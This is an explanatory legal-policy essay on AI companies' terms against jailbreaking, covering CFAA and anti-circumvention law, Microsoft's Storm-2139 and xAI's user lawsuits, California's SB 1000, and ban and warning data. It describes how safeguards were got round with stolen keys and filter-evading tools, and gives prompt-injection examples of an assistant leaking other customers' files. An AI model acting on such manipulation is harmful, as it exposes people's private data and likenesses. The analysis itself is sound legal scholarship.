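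- The anti-circumvention rule. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A trained refusal hardly seems to be such a lock, and in 2024 the Copyright Office also concluded that bypassing guardrails was not circumvention under this section.
- Interference with property. In California, a company would have to show damage to its servers or its legal interest in them, and an ordinary conversation causes none.
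- Unfair competition and trade secrets. Copyright law preempts many claims of unfair competition over copied material, and trade secret law allows people to work out a product's secrets by studying it.

### Hosted and downloadable models

The word "mirage" fits the terms of downloadable models much better than those of hosted services. Users of a hosted service have to go through the company, which can show them its terms, keep records and cut off their access.

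Meta and Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, require people to accept a clickwrap agreement before downloading from their official pages. But others upload copies elsewhere, sometimes with the license altered or missing, and anyone who downloads one of those copies hasn't accepted the agreement. Stability AI also ran a version of its image model on a page that didn't link to any terms. A copyright owner could still sue the recipient of an unauthorized copy for infringement, but not for breaching an agreement the recipient never accepted.

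The company also has no account to close. A hacking claim is even weaker than one against a jailbreaker on a hosted service, because the company has already handed over the whole model, including the parts that produce unsafe answers. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to people hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

Henderson and Lemley concede that OpenAI can deny anyone access to ChatGPT, and that some terms for hosted services may well bind users who really agreed to them, especially in the Seventh Circuit. A defender of the terms could add that courts usually enforce click-through agreements, and that a company able to ban a user in seconds has little need to sue for damages.

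Henderson and Lemley answer that a company's right to refuse service does not let it impose any condition it likes. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), for example, a court rejected Meta's contract claim over the scraping of public Facebook and Instagram pages, because Bright Data could reach them without logging in. This argument works well against terms that restrict competition or the use of public information, but less well against a ban on jailbreaking by account holders, which concerns the service itself. The main weakness of such a ban is that a breach is not worth much money.

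AI companies also have a reason not to ask courts to enforce their terms against users. They train their models on material from websites, many of which forbid scraping in their own terms. Atkinson (2025) explains in *Putting GenAI on Notice* that website owners enforce these bans only loosely, partly because it isn't always clear when the terms are enforceable. If an AI company won a strong ruling against its users, website owners might cite it against the company.

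### Statutes instead of private rules

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute can bind people who never dealt with the company, and it goes through a public process. A company writes its terms alone and enforces them when it suits its interests, so Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce bans on competition long before bans on harmful use. *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright* likewise describes mass terms of service as a kind of "private legislation". *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) warns that AI providers can use such terms to opt out of existing law.

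Henderson and Lemley acknowledge a drawback to their preference, which is that the First Amendment prevents US governments from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a company may forbid on its own service. Their preference also leaves harmless jailbreaks largely uncovered, because legislatures can outlaw fraud or fake intimate images however people make them, but few would make it an offense to talk a chatbot into swearing. That gap seems acceptable, since the company can still patch the safeguard or close the account.

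Lawmakers still have practical reasons to work through companies' terms. The company that made a model is far easier to find than everyone who has modified it, and few technical methods can control a model once people can download it. After its 2024 consultation on open models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration described a scheme in which a government agency would approve model licenses before release.

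California tried a version of this in its AI Transparency Act, which required large AI companies to embed a hidden marking in the images, video and audio their systems produced. The Act originally required these companies to make licensees promise to keep the marking working. If a company learned that a licensee had disabled it, the company had 96 hours to revoke the license, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubted that anyone would enforce such a license term in court, and thought licensees had very little incentive to comply.

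The duty to revoke was in force for less than two months. It took effect on August 2, 2026, and on September 30 California enacted a replacement, SB 1000, which applied at once. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the procedure now works as follows:

1. The company notifies each licensee of its obligations under the Act.
2. If the company knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorization or send a notice.
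3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report what it did.
4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the company must inform the state's Attorney General.

The company doesn't have to monitor its licensees. SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, with a few exemptions.

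Earlier drafts had put the duties in the license. In June, *SB 1000* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, still described them as "terms of [a] license" that companies would have to include. The August draft required companies to reserve a right to end the license, and to use that right within 72 hours. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post for software developers, explained that this worked badly for open models because common open-source licenses are irrevocable, and a developer who has published a model under one can't order strangers to stop passing on copies.

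The final version relies less on contract. A company can now send a notice instead of ending the license, and a licensee that ignores it risks action by the Attorney General rather than a breach of contract claim. This is closer to what Henderson and Lemley recommended. But the company still has to identify the licensee first, so someone who downloads the weights anonymously and strips out the marking may never receive a notice.

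## Lawsuits against users and toolmakers

As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had gone to court over its rules on responsible use. Microsoft had just filed a suit that came close, against a group that had allegedly broken into customers' accounts to make forbidden images. In July 2026, xAI sued a man who had allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of children. Of the two companies, only xAI claims breach of contract, and no court appears to have ruled in either case on whether users may jailbreak a model.

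### Microsoft and the stolen keys

Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a long random code that works like a password. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate images that its rules forbid. It concluded that a group had stolen the keys from several customers, including firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint doesn't specify exactly how the group stole them, but Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources.

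Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into people who wrote the tools, people who supplied them and people who used them. It alleges that the tools let users request images through a simple interface and sent each request to Microsoft's servers with a stolen key. It says the tools also showed when a content filter had rejected a request, and tried to stop the service from rewriting requests to make them safer. Microsoft counts thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

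Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It filed the suit under seal, presumably to avoid warning them. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. The filings became public in January 2025.

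On February 27, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified a toolmaker in Illinois, but dropped its claims against that person for the time being so that the civil suit would not complicate a possible criminal case. The complaint makes seven claims:

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access, under the CFAA | The defendants used stolen keys to enter computers that are open only to customers |
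| Circumvention, under the anti-circumvention rule | They reached Microsoft's copyrighted software with stolen keys and imitation requests, and got around its content filters |
| Supplying circumvention tools, under the same rule | They made and distributed tools designed mainly for this purpose |
| False designation of origin, under trademark law | Their images contained hidden data that named Microsoft as the source |
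| Racketeering | They ran a continuing enterprise that committed wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials |
| Trespass to property, under Virginia law | They used and burdened Microsoft's computers without permission |
| Interference with contracts, under Virginia law | They used up credit that Microsoft's customers had paid for |

None of the seven claims is for breach of contract. Microsoft devotes 13 paragraphs of the complaint to its customer agreement, code of conduct and guidance to users, but only as background. The agreement forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product. Microsoft probably didn't claim breach because, although the customers had accepted the agreement, the people who stole their keys may never have done so. It did claim breach of contract in another suit, over fraudulent certificates for software, in which it alleged that two defendants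 had opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts with it, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime*.

Microsoft's treatment of three unnamed users is the best evidence that the suit is about theft. Microsoft writes that they gained unlawful access but did not appear to make anything that violated its terms of use, yet it included them in the claims for unauthorized access and circumvention. In Microsoft's view, someone who used a stolen key to make a picture that the terms allow is still liable under the CFAA.

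These statutes also allow larger awards than a contract claim would. Under the anti-circumvention rule, Microsoft can ask for $200 to $2,500 per act instead of proving its actual loss. It alleges at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, for a total of between $500,000 and $6.25 million, and it asks for the same range again for supplying the tools. Microsoft might struggle to collect any of this money from four people abroad.

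No court is known to have decided whether Microsoft's allegations are true. To grant a preliminary injunction, a judge has to think the plaintiff will probably win, but doesn't have to decide whether the allegations are true. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its legal actions through June 2026, reports the seizure in this case but no judgment or arrest. It does report such outcomes in other cases, including prison sentences in Egypt for people who sold phishing kits.

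If the defendants never appear, the case will probably end like Microsoft's earlier suit against a North Korean hacking group. In its *Order* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction after nobody objected. A similar judgment against Storm-2139 would help Microsoft but would be a weak guide to the law, because nobody would have argued the defendants' side.

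Microsoft says the suit has already had a deterrent effect. After the court unsealed it, suspected members of the group emailed the company's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs online, so the suit may not have intimidated them much. The use of stolen keys had largely stopped before the suit began. According to the complaint, it would have continued past September 2024 if Microsoft had not canceled and replaced the keys.

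### xAI and the South Carolina user

xAI's complaint is only 12 pages long, and unlike Microsoft's it relies on the terms of service. The company, now called SpaceXSI, filed it in a federal court in Texas on July 14, 2026. The defendant is a man from South Carolina. Earlier in the year, as Maruf reported for CNN, police there had arrested him and three other men on multiple counts of alleged sexual exploitation of a minor.

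xAI alleges that he opened several accounts and entered misleading prompts to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images without the subjects' knowledge or consent. Some of the images allegedly showed children. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes the complaint at length, including four prohibitions in the company's rules:

- violating a person's privacy or right to publicity;
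- undressing real people, or otherwise altering their images to show them in a sexual context;
- depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner;
- sexualizing or exploiting children.

All four concern what the user made. xAI also alleges that he circumvented Grok's safeguards, and it repeatedly writes in its complaint that he "manipulated" Grok. But the two breaches it specifies in the quoted contract claim are violating people's privacy or publicity rights and sexualizing children. He allegedly broke those rules by manipulating Grok, but he would also have broken them if Grok had produced the same images at the first request.

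To win its contract claim, xAI has to show that the defendant accepted the terms. A judge in a different case has found Grok's notices too faint to bind users. The defendant could make the same argument about any account he opened through a similar screen, though xAI might answer that someone who opens several accounts has had several chances to read the notice.

The company wants unspecified damages and a permanent injunction. It also invokes its indemnity clause to make the man pay if the people in the images sue it. This could get around the problem of small damages. But Techdirt found no indication that any of his alleged victims had sued xAI, so he may not owe anything under the clause yet.

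Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, described the case as apparently the first that an AI company had brought against a user over what its own system produced. xAI had sued a user under its terms before, but not over Grok's output. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, had sued the company in New York, alleging that Grok made intimate images of her without her consent. xAI sued her in Texas for breaching its terms by suing in the wrong place. She has called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. Both Texas suits went to Judge Reed O'Connor.

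There is no public sign that the South Carolina man has answered the complaint. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) mentioned the suit on November 20 without reporting an answer or a ruling. A person facing criminal charges has good reason to say little in a civil case, since prosecutors could use those statements, so the court may never hear a full argument about xAI's terms.

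### Does the suit serve xAI's own defense?

When xAI sued, it was already facing lawsuits from people whose images Grok had altered. Techdirt's Mike Masnick accuses the company of trying to make one user personally responsible while leaving its own part out of the complaint. He points out that Musk had publicly enjoyed the trend of putting people in bikinis with Grok and asked for such a picture of himself. Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what they do with a tool, but he objects to a company suing over conduct it made easy and, in his view, encouraged.

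The company's arguments elsewhere give this charge some support. The Labour politician Jess Asato is suing it in London over sexualized images of her, and the company wrote in its defense of October 29 that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". This argument concerns data protection, and the company makes others, including that obviously fictitious images can't breach anyone's privacy. But as in the Texas complaint, the company places responsibility on the person who typed the request. Asato replied that the company wanted "to have it both ways", since it had built the model and rewritten users' requests to add graphic details.

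Still, a company can have a good claim against someone and also benefit from the publicity. The suit would do little for xAI's legal defense, because a judgment against this man wouldn't bind the people suing xAI, who aren't parties to the case. It could even weaken that defense. If xAI argues that he had to defeat its safeguards, he can ask how good they were, and anything he uncovers could help the people suing xAI. The more plausible benefit is that xAI can tell courts, regulators and the public that it goes after abusers. The complaint already partly does this by describing how many accounts the company has suspended and how many reports it has made to a child protection organization.

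### When breaking the terms becomes unlawful access

xAI's complaint, as reported, is about contract, while Microsoft relies on the law against hacking. The CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access" to it. Roughly, the first phrase is about outsiders and the second about insiders who go where they may not. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company can sue under it, usually if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year.

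A person with a stolen key is an outsider, so Microsoft's claim is fairly conventional. The statute is much harder to apply to someone who logs in to their own account and then breaks the rules. If a breach of the terms were enough to make access unauthorized, any company could make a use of its website a federal crime by forbidding it in the terms.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service isn't a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). University researchers planned to create fake profiles on job websites, in breach of the sites' terms, to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminate. They asked the court to declare that the First Amendment protected them from prosecution under the CFAA. Because he found no crime, Judge John Bates didn't need to decide the First Amendment question. He noted that websites'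 terms are long, change often and go largely unread, so they are a poor way to tell people what they could go to prison for.

A year later, the Supreme Court considered an insider's case in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database only for police work, so the government argued that he had exceeded his authorized access. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It asked whether the "gates" were up or down for him, meaning whether he could enter that part of the system. Because he could, his bad reason for entering didn't matter under the CFAA. The majority also warned that the government's reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

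But in a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court declined to say whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer system off limits or whether a contract or policy can do so too. An AI company could therefore still argue that its terms do this. It would have to argue that the terms limit what a user may access, because after *Van Buren* a limit on the user's purpose isn't enough.

hiQ, a small analytics company, copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which workers might quit, and LinkedIn demanded that it stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order protecting hiQ, reasoning that the concept of access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can view without a password. But later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.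 A company can thus have a weak hacking claim but a good contract claim over the same conduct, at least when the defendant is a business that copied data on a large scale.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. But it found that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers without authorization, because it kept entering them after Facebook had expressly told it to stop and had blocked its IP address. By that reasoning, an AI company that closes someone's account and tells them to stay away may have a hacking claim if they return under a false name, whether or not they try to jailbreak the model.

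### A jailbreak by a paying user

In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violating the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar treated it as an open question whether attacks on language models violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). No court appears to have settled it since. The answer depends largely on whether a safeguard counts as a gate that restricts access.

One can reasonably argue that it does, because a filter is a technical barrier, the kind of limit that *Van Buren* clearly covers. A filter is meant to keep certain outputs from certain users, and some companies lower it for customers they have approved. Microsoft, for instance, gives only trusted customers full control over the content filters on OpenAI's models. An unapproved customer who gets past a filter has obtained something that the company had reserved, by technical means, for others.

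The opposing argument seems stronger, at least for ordinary conversations. Under the Act, insiders exceed their access when they obtain or alter information in the computer that they aren't entitled to. The Supreme Court had in mind files, folders and databases. A model generates each answer when someone asks, so when it refuses to explain how pickpockets work, there is no stored file of pickpocketing advice for the user to unlock by rewording the request. The user sends the refused request and the successful one to the same model, with the same access.

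It would also be hard to say when the offense began, because a model may refuse a question in the morning and answer the same question in the afternoon. If its refusals counted as barriers to access, a user who pressed "retry" could be committing a federal crime. This reading would turn a great deal of normal use into hacking, and courts are supposed to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

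The CFAA fits better when someone manipulates a model into disclosing stored information. Suppose a company's assistant can search customer files, and a user tricks it into providing another customer's invoices. The user was not allowed to see those invoices, and only the model prevented access to them. This is close to the Supreme Court's picture of a closed gate, even though the user got through by typing sentences. A prompt injection that makes someone's assistant send private emails to a stranger is an even clearer case, because the stranger had no permission to use that assistant.

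Even if a court accepted that a jailbreak exceeds authorized access, a company suing a subscriber would need a different part of the Act from the one in Microsoft's complaint, because that offense requires access "without authorization" and doesn't mention exceeding authorized access. The company would also need to show a $5,000 loss. The invented subscriber's jailbreak cost $41 at most, far less than that, and in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court suggested that the loss has to come from technological harm, such as damaged files. The cost of responding to an offense can count, but a company would struggle to argue that by fixing a flaw in its own filter it was repairing damage the user had done.

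### Is a safeguard a lock on a copyrighted work?

Congress passed the anti-circumvention rule in response to people who copied films and music by breaking their encryption. The rule protects only a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work, but it also forbids supplying tools designed mainly to get around such a measure. Microsoft probably used the rule because it covers toolmakers.

Microsoft identifies two locks. The more conventional claim concerns the system of keys that admits customers to its software, but courts disagree even about stolen passwords. In 2004 a federal court in New York held that someone who enters another person's valid password hasn't circumvented anything, because the lock worked as designed and the intruder only lacked permission. A California court took the opposite view in 2010. Microsoft also alleges that the group altered its requests to imitate those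 of real customers, which gives it an additional argument.

The other lock is the content filter. Microsoft says the filtering software is itself a copyrighted work, and that by bypassing it the defendants reached parts of the software they could not otherwise have accessed. If a court agreed, a paying customer who jailbroke an image generator might also be liable for damages of at least $200 per successful attempt.

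This is the weakest part of Microsoft's theory. A person who gets a forbidden picture past a filter obtains the picture without seeing, copying or taking the filter's code, and the company probably has no copyright in the picture. The Copyright Office's 2024 conclusion that bypassing guardrails isn't circumvention also weakens the theory. In a 2004 dispute about garage door openers, the Federal Circuit held that the rule covers only access reasonably related to copyright infringement, and a user who gets a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse usually infringes nobody's copyright.

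The companies do have one helpful precedent, *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold software that played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms of use forbade. Blizzard used a program to detect such software and disconnect the players using it, and MDY designed its product to escape detection. MDY asked a court to declare that it wasn't infringing Blizzard's rights, and Blizzard counterclaimed. The Ninth Circuit held that players who broke the ban didn't infringe Blizzard's copyright, but that MDY had broken the anti-circumvention rule because the detection program controlled access to the game's world of sights and sounds. The court also held that breaking this rule doesn't require a link to copyright infringement.

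That decision shows that a measure for catching rule-breakers can count as a lock, even when customers have paid for access. AI companies could cite it against people who sell tools for evading their filters. But Blizzard owned the artistic work that its lock protected. An AI company would have to identify a work of its own that the jailbreak gave access to, and a fraudulent email or fake photograph that the model has just made would not qualify.

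### What would remain without the theft or the crime

If one of Storm-2139's customers had opened a legitimate account, paid the bill and made the same celebrity images by jailbreaking the model, Microsoft's racketeering claim would fail, because it rests on fraud with stolen credentials. The claim for interference with contracts would also fail, since no other customer would have lost any credit. The CFAA claim would be doubtful for the reasons already given, and the trespass claim would be hard to sustain over a few requests from a paying customer. Microsoft could still use trademark law if the customer spread images that misleadingly named it as their source, and it could try its argument about filters. Its simplest claim would be breach of contract, which it didn't bring against Storm-2139.

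xAI already has the contract claim, and there the illegal content does most of the work. If the South Carolina man had used the same tricks to get a rude limerick about his neighbor, he might still have broken a rule about safeguards. But he would have caused no loss worth suing over and left nobody likely to bring a claim that he would have to cover. It is hard to imagine xAI filing that case, or a judge showing much interest in it.

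Microsoft's suit is based on theft and fraud, and xAI's on images that are illegal to make whether or not the user has to bypass safeguards, so jailbreaking isn't central to either. Both companies mention their safeguards mainly to show that the defendants acted deliberately and that the companies had taken precautions.

An anti-manipulation clause could matter more in a suit against someone who sells jailbreaks to subscribers without stealing anything. The seller may never have accepted the AI company's terms, but the buyers have, and many US states allow a company to sue an outsider who knowingly induces its customers to break their contracts. Blizzard also made this claim against the seller of the cheating software. Unlike anything in Microsoft's complaint, the claim would depend on the clause, because without it the buyers would not break their contracts by jailbreaking. The company would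 still have to prove that the seller knew of the terms and that the breaches had harmed it.

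## Monitoring, bans and whether they deter misuse

AI companies rarely sue their users. When they catch someone breaking the rules, they are much more likely to send a warning or close the account. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts. A ban can deter people only if they expect to be caught and would mind losing access. Businesses would probably mind far more than people with free accounts, but almost nobody has tested this on an AI service.

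### From a flagged message to a closed account

Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar procedures, the former in *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* and the latter in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). In order of severity, the steps are roughly these:

1. Detection. OpenAI scans activity with classifiers (programs that sort content into acceptable and suspect), reasoning models and blocklists. It also uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Some cases start with a report from another user.
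2. Human review. OpenAI's staff may look at what the software has flagged, but the company doesn't promise that they always will.
3. Warning. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its policy. Developers who use its API get a warning when violations across their whole account pass a threshold.
4. Throttling and limits. Anthropic may slow down a user's access or restrict it. OpenAI may stop a user from sharing a particular piece of content.
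5. Suspension. Anthropic can put a whole organization on hold because of unusual activity, even if a given member has done nothing wrong.
6. Ban. Anthropic's grounds include repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from a country it doesn't serve.
7. Appeal. Anthropic's banned users log in to the closed account to find the appeal form. They can also delete the account and usually export their data. OpenAI takes appeals by email and may penalize people who misuse the complaints process.

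Companies can skip enforcement steps such as warnings. OpenAI considers the seriousness of the violation and the user's record, so someone who uploads images of child abuse will probably be banned without a warning.

Human review is slow and expensive, but without it, companies would ban many innocent users. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100,000 of whom misuse it, and its software flags 90% of the misusers and 0.5% of everyone else. The software would then flag 90,000 misusers and 499,500 innocent people. If the company banned them all without checking, about 85% of the banned users would be innocent. More cautious software would flag fewer innocent people, but it would also miss more misuse.

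### Eleven million bans in six months

Anthropic publishes its ban counts every six months. The newest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and older ones are in its *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 edition of *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources* by No AI Lockout, a campaign site that collects companies' disclosures about closed accounts.

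| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic gives no reason. It may have gained users, improved its detection or cracked down on people who open accounts in bulk. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy when describing the bans, but by January 2026 it also listed its terms of service and its rule on supported regions. If it began to count bans it had previously left out, the periods aren't comparable.

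Anthropic doesn't break down its total of banned accounts by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many people it banned for jailbreaking. The total also counts accounts rather than people, and one person with the right software can open hundreds. Above all, it leaves out the rule-breakers Anthropic never caught. A higher total could mean that more people are breaking the rules because bans don't deter them, or that Anthropic is catching a larger share of those who do, which should improve deterrence.

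OpenAI publishes even less about bans, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for closed accounts. The page does list 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the same period. About 84% of these came from hash-matching, which recognizes known images that people upload and has little to do with jailbreaks.

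EU law requires OpenAI to publish figures on its moderation in Europe, but they are hard to interpret. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company explains that it files warnings under "suspension", so the suspension total includes many people who only got a warning. It also counts each action separately, so removing a post and closing the author's account count as two actions.

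### Wrongful bans and second accounts

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about one in every 270. The real number of wrongful bans is probably higher, because not everyone who is wrongly banned appeals. It is surely lower than 1.2 million, the number Anthropic would have overturned if all 11.4 million banned accounts had appealed and succeeded at the same rate as those that did. Innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers do.

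Online platforms reverse a larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed. Anthropic's lower rate doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes, because most of the platforms' decisions probably concerned individual posts, and a company can also keep its rate low by rejecting good appeals.

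Technical faults cause some wrongful bans. On June 5, 2026, a fault at OpenAI suspended some users' accounts, and the company restored them within about five hours of identifying the problem, according to a copy of its status log in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). Other cases are harder to assess. In early November, many people complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts, in some cases without sending an email. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, found that the complaints came mostly from people who had shared accounts or resold access, though some said they had done neither. OpenAI had not commented, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) also described the reports as unverified. Some of those affected said they had lost saved chats, which for a freelancer might mean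 losing work for a client.

Bans sometimes hit innocent users, and they don't always keep banned users out. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a person's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI closed it after a human review. The company didn't tell the police, because it saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. The following February, the person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town, killing eight people, six of them at a secondary school, DW reported.

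OpenAI discovered that the killer had used a second account only after the killer's name became public. Its system for recognizing banned users who return had missed the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She promised better detection of repeat offenders and wrote that the company would have referred the first account to the police under its newer rules. It is unknown whether closing the second account would have changed anything, but the case shows that a ban can fail to keep out even a user whose account human reviewers had already examined.

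Around November 2, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心. This should hinder people who resell subscriptions, but it doesn't cover free accounts, which are the easiest to replace.

### What a ban costs the person who gets it

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of criminological research, concluded that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One likely reason is that people who don't expect to be caught hardly think about the punishment.

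A company that hosts a model can check every message, whereas the police see very few burglaries as they happen. But the company can't do much to the people it catches. Apart from a small chance of a lawsuit or a report to the police, the worst they face is losing their account.

A simple model compares what someone gains from misuse with their expected loss, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if detected. The table applies the model to two users, and all its figures are invented.

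| | Person with a throwaway free account | Business that depends on access |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from misuse | $3 worth of amusement | $3,000 |
| Loss if banned | $5 worth of time to open a new account | $200,000 in lost sales and rebuilding |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 2% |
| Expected cost | $1 | $4,000 |
| Chance of detection at which misuse stops paying | 60% | 1.5% |

Only the business is deterred, even though it is ten times less likely to be caught. To deter the other user by detection alone, the company would have to catch 60% of such cases, and it would probably ban many innocent people. It could instead make accounts harder to replace. If requiring a new phone number raised the cost of opening an account to $25 in time and trouble, the user's expected cost at the old detection rate would be $5, more than the $3 gain.

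A business also has reason to supervise its own customers. Anthropic adds up violations across a developer's whole account, so a company that builds a homework tutor on Claude could get a warning for what pupils type into it. Many of those pupils will never have heard of Anthropic's policy, but the company can block those who violate it.

People act on how likely they think detection is, which can differ a lot from the real likelihood. If a company catches every jailbreak but does nothing for a month, users will conclude that nobody is watching. This is a good argument for warnings, which show users that the company has noticed without penalizing them.

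### What experiments with warnings have found

Terms of service can hardly deter people who have never read them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

That figure probably carries over to chatbots, where users don't have to open the terms either. But whether users have read the terms matters less for jailbreaking than for some other rules. Someone who has just had a request refused knows that the company doesn't want the model to answer it, even if they haven't read the policy. Few people, however, would guess that a ban on "unsolicited safety testing" exists.

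Warnings reach people at a better moment, while they are misusing a system. Maimon, Alper, Sobesto and Cukier tested them on hackers in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014). They set up computers for intruders to break into, some of which displayed a warning once the intruder was inside. They ran the experiment twice, first with 86 computers and 1,058 break-ins, then with 502 computers and 3,768 break-ins. The warning shortened intruders' visits but didn't make them leave at once or come back less often.

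Prichard and colleagues got a stronger result with people looking for pornography. For *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022), they built a fake site that claimed to offer such material, a legal stand-in for images of child abuse. They randomly assigned 419 people who tried to reach it to go straight to the site or to see one of four warnings first. About three-quarters of the people who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw one. Warnings about harm and warnings about the law both had an effect, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation.

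For AI companies, these studies show that a warning at the moment of misuse can change what some people do next. A warning also costs far less than a ban and does little damage if the company has made a mistake. The effect on AI users would probably differ in size, though. People in the pornography experiment faced a possible crime, may have been embarrassed, and could leave with one click. Someone rewording a question about pickpockets has no reason to be embarrassed. Many jailbreakers also treat a refusal as a challenge, so they might see a warning only as a sign that they are getting close.

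Like jailbreakers, the intruders in the hacking experiment had already decided to get past a barrier, which suggests that a warning would only partly discourage persistent jailbreakers. But paying subscribers have more reason to take a warning seriously than the intruders did, because the company has their names and card numbers, while the intruders were hard to identify.

No AI company appears to have published an experiment of this kind on its own users. A company could easily run one by sending warnings to a random half of the users it flags for minor violations and comparing how many in each half break the rules again. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably already have the data for at least a rough comparison. Without such evidence, the best test of rules and threats on an AI service is an unplanned episode.

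### Grok's images: a threat to users, then a change to the product

In December 2025, xAI introduced image-editing tools for Grok that let anyone on X reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it. Grok would then post the result publicly. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that faking an intimate image of someone used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. With Grok, a user could do all of this with one public message.

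The companies' rules already banned the worst of what followed. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and the sexualization of children, and X had its own rules against sexual images made without consent. It was less clear whether editing a photo of a clothed woman to put her in a bikini broke xAI's policy, because the explicit ban on undressing real people seems to have come later.

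In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos. Elon Musk joined in on December 31 by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

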